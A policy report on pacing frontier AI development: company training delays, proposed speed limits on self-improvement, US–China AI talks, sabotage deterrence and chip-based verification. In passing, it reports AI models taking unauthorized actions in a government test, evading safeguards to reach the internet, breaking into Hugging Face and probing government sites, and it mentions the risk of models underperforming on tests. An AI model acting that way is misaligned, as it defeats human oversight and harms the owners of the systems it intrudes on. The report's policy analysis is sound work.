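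The phrase "the United States' lead" can also be read in two ways that imply quite different policies. A country that starts twelve months ahead and falls back to three is still in the lead, but it has lost three-quarters of its margin. If preserving the lead only means staying ahead, the US could slow down substantially on its own, whereas preserving the full margin would allow almost no unilateral slowdown. Officials could support the same plan and later disagree about whether it permitted a particular delay.

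### What Anthropic delayed

Amodei disclosed the training delay in Part 2. Anthropic had postponed its next model's pretraining, the initial stage in which a model learns from very large amounts of data, from November to January. It wanted at least six more weeks to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment, and Amodei said he would extend the delay if he was not satisfied with the progress by January.

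| Company | Disclosed | What it held back | What prompted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | August | Two weeks of reinforcement learning on models meant for release; its largest planned run, with no end date given | The Hugging Face break-in and Astra's hacking abilities |
| Anthropic | Start of September | Several weeks of training on unreleased models | Two incidents, including unauthorized actions by Claude Mythos 5 in a UK government test |
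| OpenAI | September | Training and testing of its most capable models | A model that got around safeguards and reached the internet |
| Anthropic | November 30 | At least six weeks of pretraining | No incident, according to Amodei |

KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* counted OpenAI's September pause as its second in three months. The first three entries were responses to something that had gone wrong. Anthropic's November delay is the clearest case of a company slowing down before anything had gone wrong. An OpenAI researcher who posts as Roon had asked for that kind of slowdown after the August pauses.

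The evaluation group METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). At that rate, stopping completely for six weeks would give up about as much progress as Anthropic made in twelve weeks a year earlier.

Anthropic continued its smaller-scale research during the pause, which Amodei expects to recover "some (but far from all) of the delay", as quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model* (2026). Anthropic will therefore lose less than six weeks unless he extends the delay.

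*Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic made other changes at the same time. The company paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better tools for detecting misuse. It is moving more than 100 technical staff, including several senior leaders of its capabilities work, to alignment, security and safeguards, after moving dozens in earlier months. It will also wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it in research on successor models.

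Some observers doubted that the delay was real. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quoted the announcement on LessWrong, where a reader called Archimedes asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining one set of models and had planned to spend these weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another reader, Jacob Young, replied that an employee would probably expose such a blatant deception. The staff transfers are better evidence of a real delay than the dates are, because a company loses something by moving senior researchers off its most valuable work, even if the schedule was convenient.

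Investors did not seem to mind the six-week delay. Anthropic had first sold shares to the public on November 19, and its share price rose 15.9 percent on the day of the announcement. Other news may have contributed to the rise, but the delay clearly did not cause the collapse in confidence that a company in a close race might fear.

### Why one company cannot spend the country's lead

The US lead over China is the lead of whichever American company is furthest ahead. If two companies are level and one slows down, the American frontier keeps moving at the other's pace.

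Anthropic and OpenAI were almost level when Amodei announced the delay. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on November 9. It scored 174 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, five points above the previous record, held by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. That is roughly four months of progress at the index's recent rate of about 14 points a year. But Anthropic's lead among released models lasted only about a week. On November 17, Epoch AI reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that OpenAI's newer model had roughly tied Fable 5.2.

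Suppose that companies A and B are each six months ahead of China and company C is five months ahead. If A alone delays by six weeks, its lead falls to four and a half months, but the US lead stays at six because of B. If A and B both delay, C takes over the frontier and the US lead falls to five months. The US frontier slows by the full six weeks only if all three delay. A company that slows down alone therefore bears the whole commercial loss without delaying the frontier, although it makes its own next model safer. This is why Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

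The companies' safety policies reflect this problem. Anthropic once committed to pausing the training of powerful models if their capabilities outgrew its ability to control them. It withdrew that commitment in February 2026, when it revised its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out its safety rules. In the new text, as quoted by Axios, Anthropic warns that if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the result could be "a world that is less safe".

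The April 2025 version of OpenAI's equivalent, the Preparedness Framework, had a similar clause. OpenAI could adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, but it would have to announce the change and judge that the change did not meaningfully increase overall risk. The company decided in August 2026 to rewrite the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

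RogerDearnaley, another participant in the LessWrong discussion, explains the reasoning with rough probabilities. In this example, Anthropic's leaders think AI development has an 80 percent chance of going well if they build it quickly, but only 60 percent if a rival does, so stopping alone would lower the chance of a good outcome by 20 percentage points. The argument depends on the company's estimate of its own carefulness, and every company has a reason to think itself the careful one. If they all reason this way, they all keep racing, even if they would all prefer a joint slowdown.

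Amodei thinks competition can also improve safety. In what he calls a race to the top, a company adopts a responsible practice and wins recruits and customers because of it, which leads its rivals to copy it. He admits that this works better for the leading company and that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026) objects in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic is also encouraging its rivals to race toward superintelligence, and that even the best current practices are badly inadequate.

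The events of 2026 offer some support for each view. The two leading companies held back training within weeks of each other, and Nolan describes them as competing to look more attentive to safety. But they were also trying not to slow down so much that customers left. On November 29, the day before Amodei announced the delay, Google DeepMind attributed a leap in its Gemini models to AI's help in building AI, a kind of progress Amodei wants to limit.

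If the companies agreed to slow down together, none would have to go first, but the agreement might be illegal. Antitrust law restricts agreements in which competitors limit what they produce, and a pact to delay new models could look like one. Amodei says that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and will need government support. The companies would also have to agree on what to limit. The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* predicted that OpenAI would soon discover how hard it was to pace AI, let alone to get every frontier developer to agree on a method.

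Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded an AI standards nonprofit, wants predictable pacing that outsiders can verify, instead of separate decisions by each company. He told Nolan that companies also need to use the extra time to build serious preventive controls, which he thought were still missing.

### Limits that would cover every company

A law could slow all the American companies together, which would let the country use its lead. In his November essay, Amodei asks Congress for a law with five parts: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and the power to block models whose capabilities pass certain thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security.

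Under the speed limit, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve later ones. Anthropic's voluntary 14-day wait is a small first step toward this. Suppose a company trains such a model every six months, and each wait delays the next model by the full length of the wait. A 14-day wait would cut the company's pace to 93 percent of normal, a 60-day wait to 75 percent, and a 90-day wait to 67 percent. If all American companies waited and China kept its normal pace, a six-month US lead would last two years under the 60-day rule and a year and a half under the 90-day rule. The real slowdown would probably be smaller, because researchers could keep using older models during the wait.

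The rule would slow ordinary AI progress modestly and runaway self-improvement much more, because a sixty-day wait adds a third to a six-month cycle but would double a two-month one. Faster progress would also make the rule a greater disadvantage in a race, since a follower without it could go through several generations while the leader waited.

OpenAI proposed a different kind of limit on the same day. *People must remain in control of the future*, by Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, argues for limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Companies would have to show they had enough safeguards before passing each capability threshold, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improved. OpenAI suggests measuring capability by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text.

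In *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, Constantin (2026) points out that the proposal does not specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. OpenAI wants shared rules mainly because they would keep cautious companies from falling behind. It said its September pause had come "at a real competitive cost".

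Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in Congress with one Republican backer. The act would let the government require limits on how fast AI capabilities grow, place government evaluators inside AI companies, and make developers liable for harm that their models' unintended actions cause to others. Like two rival proposals, it would also let the government block dangerous models.

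Most of the draft's measures would take effect 18 months after passage, so even if Congress passed it early in 2027, they would not start until the second half of 2028. In September 2026, Amodei thought that a group of agents capable of taking over the internet might be only 6 to 12 months away. The measures could therefore start a year or more after the danger they were meant to prevent.

### The objection that China would win

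House Speaker Mike Johnson and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent responded to calls for pacing by warning about losing to China. Bessent did so even though he had reportedly wanted Trump to sign the voluntary review order in May. Trump and David Sacks had already used the same argument against milder measures.

The objection is stronger against pacing than it was against those measures. A speed limit would slow development as well as the release of finished models, and an American law would not bind Chinese companies. If AI soon does most AI research, a country that waits 90 days between generations could lose much more than 90 days of progress to one that does not wait.

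Supporters such as Amodei and Mowshowitz reply that the US has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions and has other ways to hold China back. This is a modest form of the argument that a wide lead makes a slowdown easier. Both support three bills on chips: the MATCH Act, the AI Overwatch Act and the Chip Security Act.

The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, instead read pacing as a way to protect US dominance. Amodei's wording makes that reading easy, because he tells Americans that they can pace without losing their lead, and he wants to keep the export controls that help maintain it. These assurances may be necessary to win support in Washington, but they give China a reason to reject the third step.

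RogerDearnaley suspects that the state of the race did influence the companies. He thinks Anthropic and OpenAI had made distillation much harder, Chinese companies had begun to fall behind, and American leaders became less afraid that they would catch up. His account would support the view that a wide lead makes a slowdown easier. It fits the timing of the November delay, which came as reports appeared that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind.

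It fits the earlier events less well. The employees published their letter in the month that Kimi K3 appeared to have cut the US lead over China to weeks, and the companies held back training over the next two months, so a narrow lead did not prevent either. But the delays lasted only weeks, and several followed incidents that the companies could hardly ignore. They do not show whether an American company would accept a delay as long as the country's whole lead.

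## The US–China talks of 2026

Amodei's plan for pacing frontier AI development eventually requires the US and Chinese governments to coordinate. They had already agreed to talk about AI when he published it in September 2026. President Trump and President Xi Jinping met three times between May and November. They set up a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting accidents, but none of their agreements limits how fast either country develops AI.

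### Three summits and a hotline

The two governments had already held talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* reports that those talks produced no joint statement, no shared project and no rules.

Trump visited Beijing from May 13 to 15, 2026. The leaders discussed AI only lightly, according to CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*, and neither government's summary of the meeting mentioned the technological rivalry. A few days later, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman confirmed that the two sides had agreed to start "an intergovernmental dialogue on artificial intelligence", the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard reported.

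Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led the talks for the US. That spring he had criticized Senator Bernie Sanders for inviting two Chinese AI experts to a discussion on Capitol Hill. Bessent wrote that the real threat to AI safety was letting any other country "set the global standard", according to the Washington Examiner's *The US-China AI war heats up* (2026). That view doesn't rule out talks with China, but it leaves little room for rules that the two countries write together.

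The first session took place alongside trade negotiations on the weekend before Xi's state visit to Washington (he was in the US from September 23 to 25). The White House published the results in a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). According to the summary in Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026), the two sides would hold a dialogue on risks and benefits, meet again by November and open a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The fact sheet calls AI "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, so the name does not mean that the talks cover only systems far beyond human ability. China's version, in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), describes the same dialogue and channel but uses the term AI.

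A quick warning through the channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. If the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in the summer had entered a Chinese network instead, China might have mistaken the break-in for a deliberate attack. But Berkowitz notes that the governments had not explained which incidents would qualify or what they would tell each other. In mid-November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that they still had not said who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

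People close to the Chinese negotiators hoped the two sides would agree at the next session on what counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control, according to *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* by 玉渊谭天, a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster. They also wanted rules on which incidents each side must report, how soon, and what would happen if it didn't.

Bessent described a similar agenda on November 10. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that he expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models. It is unclear whether the November session took place. On November 24, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described it as planned for that month. Gilad Abiri, the critic of the "Regulation Sacrifice", wrote the Caixin article and wants the governments to discuss next what developers must do before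 releasing a system.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Xi called for coordination against AI's safety risks and said AI must always remain under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). At the same gathering, Trump said the US opposed global rules that might constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The new American rule on renting chips to Chinese companies took effect that day.

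Bessent said afterwards that the leaders had agreed on one principle, that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This broadens a 2024 understanding between Xi and President Biden, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the new principle would work.

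A country could do everything on this list without slowing its AI training. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) states that the dialogue carries no commitment to slow AI development. According to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Trump cited the US lead in September as his reason for avoiding new guardrails. He had given the same reason in May for refusing to sign the order on voluntary reviews. The lead looked wide in May and narrower by September, and both times the governments agreed to little more than talks.

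### The same gap as a reason to talk and a reason to wait

Anthropic argued in May that talks with China are most likely to succeed if the US keeps "a large capabilities advantage". It thinks a lead would give the US more influence over AI safety in China and help democracies get favorable terms from authoritarian states. On this view, the US should widen its lead before it negotiates.

Brundage and Werner (2025), in *America First Meets Safety First*, start from the same narrow gap and recommend that the US and China begin talks immediately. They accept that export controls have slowed China, but think the controls can only delay its development of very powerful AI, because China has enough skilled engineers and the US cannot keep computing power from it forever. They also doubt that the US can stay far ahead by building bigger models, since each tenfold increase in compute brings much less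 than a tenfold improvement in performance. They still want the US to compete hard during the talks.

Their argument depends less on the size of the US lead than it first appears to. A Chinese system that helps someone design a pathogen is dangerous even if the best American system is a year ahead. This kind of risk depends on when China reaches the dangerous level, and a wider US lead only delays that. The lead matters more for the decision to slow down alone. With a three-month lead, the US can get a long slowdown only through an agreement, but with an eighteen-month lead it could realistically slow down alone and would need China's consent less.

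Michael Rosen draws the opposite conclusion from the narrow gap in the *Washington Examiner* article. He cites a Stanford University report in which Anthropic's best model led its Chinese counterpart by only 2.7 percent, and concludes that the US should tighten export controls. He compares asking for Chinese advice on AI safety to consulting arsonists about fires.

Two Washington think tanks put more weight on the danger. On September 10, the Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) urged the governments to discuss pacing at that month's session, starting by defining urgent safety concerns and sharing research. Four days later, the Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) said AI topped the summit agenda because of fears of a catastrophe. Its full title adds that readers should not count the two leaders out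 either, though so far the advice not to count on them has held up better.

Chinese officials and scholars support talks in general but say less about the terms. The commentary on the November session calls for China to participate fully in AI discussions and for more countries to have a say. Tsinghua CISS, a security research center in Beijing, worries that distrust could lead each side's measures to provoke the other's and undermine the dialogue. It cites American restrictions on Chinese robots and power equipment, and a Chinese government database that reported a "backdoor" in Anthropic's Claude, after which Alibaba stopped its staff from using the model.

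These statements leave open whether China would accept a slowdown that left it behind the US. The Global Times's suspicion of pacing and China's long effort to make its own chips suggest it would resist one. Xi's calls for human control are compatible with many agreements, including some that would require the US to give up its lead.

### Equal slowdown or equal ceiling

Two agreements can treat both countries equally but affect the gap between them differently. An equal slowdown, in which each country cuts its pace by the same fraction, preserves the gap. Under an equal ceiling, neither may build AI above a certain level, so the leader stops there while the follower catches up.

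Suppose China starts six months behind and both countries would otherwise keep their normal pace. The table measures progress and gaps in months of normal progress.

| Agreement | US progress after two years | Gap after one year | Gap after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24 months | 6 months | 6 months |
| Both at half speed | 12 months | 6 months | 6 months |
| Ceiling 12 months above today's US level | 12 months | 6 months | 0 |
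| US at half speed, China at three-quarters | 12 months | 3 months | 0 |

All three agreements hold the American frontier to the same level after two years, so each delays it by twelve months. They differ in the level China reaches. The US would prefer equal speeds, which keep it ahead, while China would prefer the ceiling.

An equal slowdown is even better for the US than the table suggests. If both countries moved at half speed, China would need twelve months instead of six to catch up to the current US level, so the US lead, measured in time, would double. A full freeze at each country's present level would make the lead permanent. Chinese negotiators could reasonably see either proposal as a way to keep China in second place.

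A ceiling has a different drawback for the US. If the agreement collapsed after two years, the US would have to race from a level start. In return for giving up its lead, the US would get China to stop at the ceiling instead of overtaking it, which no unilateral slowdown can do. The US would also still have more chips. If it kept nine times China's compute, it could quickly pull ahead again, so China might demand limits on chips as well as capabilities.

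The extra safety work also happens at different times. Under the ceiling in the table, American companies develop at full speed for a year and then stop for a year. This resembles the late pause that Greenblatt and Larsen recommend, since researchers would have more capable AI to help them during the pause. Developing at half speed spreads the delay over both years, which gives more warning of new dangers but less time for safety work when AI can help most.

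The last row of the table is a compromise in which the gap closes gradually. The two sides could also stop partway by agreeing to equal speeds after the first year, which would leave the US with half its original lead. They have less to argue about if the gap is narrow at the start. With a lead of one month, the equal slowdown and the ceiling give almost the same result, but with a lead of eighteen months, the US would give up all of that lead by choosing the ceiling.

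### What each side expects without a deal

Neither country has to accept an agreement that it thinks is worse than competing. Suppose the US expects to be A months ahead at some future date if there is no deal, while China expects to be C months behind. The US would give up u months of its expected lead to make AI development safer, and China would accept falling c months further behind for the same reason. The US then accepts any final gap of at least A − u, and China accepts any gap of at most C + c. A gap that satisfies both exists only if

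A − C ≤ u + c.

This condition depends on how far the two governments disagree about the future and how much each would sacrifice for safety, not on the size of the present lead.

For example, suppose each country would accept a deal that left it up to three months worse off than it expects to be without one. If American officials expect to be nine months ahead, roughly the largest gap forecast in recent reports, and Chinese officials expect to have caught up, their expectations differ by more than the six months they would give up between them, so no deal is possible. If the new chip rule leads Chinese officials to expect to be three months behind, a deal is just possible, at an American lead of six months. If both sides expect a nine-month American lead, both would accept a lead of six to twelve months. If both expect to be level, both would accept anything from a three-month American lead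 to a three-month Chinese one.

The US and China can therefore reach an agreement whether the US is well ahead or the two are level, provided both see the situation the same way. Anthropic's policy of widening the lead would get the US better terms, but it would make a deal more likely only if it lowered China's expectations by more than it raised America's. A narrow lead makes a deal more likely if Americans conclude that they cannot win outright, but less likely if China concludes that it will soon be ahead and has no reason to stop.

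This model leaves out the fear of cheating and treats every month of lead as equally valuable. A government that expected a particular month to bring permanent dominance would be less willing to trade it away. The model suggests a use for the exchange of testing methods that Bessent proposed. If the two governments gave their AI models the same tests, they might disagree less about the gap, and A and C would move closer together. Raising u and c is harder. *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026) notes that Trump has repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity, so he probably would not give up much of the lead to reduce that danger.

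### Sabotage and pre-emption

So far, China's alternative to a deal has been to keep racing. A country that expects to lose a race might also attack the leader's project. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, builds on this possibility. Hendrycks directs the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang headed the data company Scale AI at the time. They argue that a country cannot safely ignore a rival about to gain lasting dominance through superintelligence, so it would sabotage the rival's project first. It would use covert cyberattacks to spoil training runs or, if those failed, strike data centers.

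"Superintelligence Strategy" describes a standoff in which each country holds back from a bid for dominance because it expects the other to wreck the attempt. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. It argues that this already describes the US and China, and opposes a secret American crash program because China would probably notice and respond. It also suggests building data centers far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people and be less likely to start a wider war.

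People who want the US to race usually assume that superintelligence would give the winner a decisive military advantage. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue that if this is true, China has a strong reason to prevent an American victory, by force if necessary. They also argue that racing makes the winner more likely to lose control of its AI. Even if the winner keeps control, the few people who command the system could become too powerful for a democracy to restrain. They call this a trust dilemma, in which each country would rather stop if the other stops but races if it doubts the other's word. In that case, better verification could be enough to end the race, which would not be true if each country preferred to race whatever the other did.

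Both arguments count against a wide and growing lead. To see when China might gain from an attack, suppose it would lose 100 units from permanent American dominance and 20 from retaliation, and that an attack has a 50 percent chance of preventing dominance. China gains by attacking only if it thinks the chance of American dominance is above 40 percent, because half of 40 percent of 100 is 20. A steady six-month lead might never raise China's estimate that high, but a visibly accelerating lead could. Brundage and Werner list other things China might do if it believed that American AI threatened the Communist Party's rule, including bringing forward an invasion of Taiwan, attacking weak points in the chip supply and merging its AI companies into one national project. They want the US to reassure China that it does not intend to use AI to destabilize the Chinese government.

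It is doubtful that China would see the danger in time. Satellites can find a data center but cannot show that the AI inside has begun to improve itself. In *AI 2027*, the step from automated research to superintelligence takes a few months. A government that waited for clear evidence might therefore act too late, but an early attack might hit an ordinary commercial project. Large American model releases do alarm people in China, though such alarm falls far short of a decision to attack. Anthropic quotes a Chinese cybersecurity analyst who said of Mythos Preview that China was "still sharpening our swords" while the other side had mounted a Gatling gun.

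Sabotage might also achieve too little to deter anyone. A company can store copies of its model's weights and move its work to other sites, so an attack may delay it by only weeks. The attacker would still risk retaliation from a country with nuclear weapons. If the US doubted that China would take that risk, the threat would not restrain the US. A threat to strike is most credible when the attacker can state in advance what would provoke it, and neither government has publicly done so for AI.

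The reasons for pre-emption disappear if no lead can be decisive, as Arbel and Tokson expect. Anthropic also rejects the idea of a race that one side wins conclusively, but it expects an advantage in chips to compound into a durable lead, which might provoke an attack. If Anthropic is right about the durable lead, a US government that widened it would have a greater need to show that it was not about to use it for dominance. A slowdown that China could verify would be one way to show this.

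### What inspectors would have to show

The 2026 agreements need almost no verification. Each government will learn whether the other uses the incident channel, though it may not learn about incidents the other conceals. The principle on military AI would be very hard to check, because a weapon that requires human approval can look identical to one that doesn't, and a software update could remove the requirement.

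A limit on pace or capability would require much more. Inspectors would have to show that they knew where nearly all the advanced chips were, what the chips were doing, and how capable the resulting models were. Brundage and Werner expect verification to rely on tracking computing power. Yonadav Shavit described how this could work in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), whose title refers to a language model:

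1. Software built into each chip occasionally saves a snapshot of the model weights in its memory.
2. The developer keeps enough records of each training run to prove to inspectors how it produced those weights.
3. Governments track chips from the factory onward, so that nobody can gather a large number in secret.

Inspectors could check a random sample of chips instead of every one. If a forbidden run used 1 percent of a country's declared chips, inspectors who checked 300 at random would have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one of the chips involved, since 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.95. The required sample would be about the same size whether the country had declared a hundred thousand chips or ten million.

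Undeclared chips are a bigger problem, because no sample would include them. China would have to admit to holding smuggled chips before anyone could monitor them, and might refuse unless the US promised not to punish the buyers. Chinese companies also rent chips in other countries, whose governments would have to let inspectors in.

The equal slowdown and the equal ceiling need different evidence to verify. Tests could show whether a model exceeded a ceiling, provided inspectors knew the model existed and it did not deliberately underperform. There is no agreed way to measure a country's pace, which depends on new ideas as well as on chips. A limit on the compute used in each training run is easier to check, but better methods would gradually weaken it. A ban on runaway self-improvement is harder still to check, because chips running AI systems that do AI research look much like chips serving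 customers.

Parts of such a system exist inside the US, where Anthropic has begun to give outside evaluators regular access. The two governments announced nothing in 2026 that lets either inspect the other's chips or models. They would also have to agree on equipment that neither could use for spying, while each suspects that the other's technology has hidden flaws.

Brundage and Werner suggest modeling a first step on the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, in which American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites. The United States and China could each let the other monitor one harmless training run at a data center both had approved. They could test the monitoring equipment this way without slowing down or first agreeing on whether China would be allowed to catch up.
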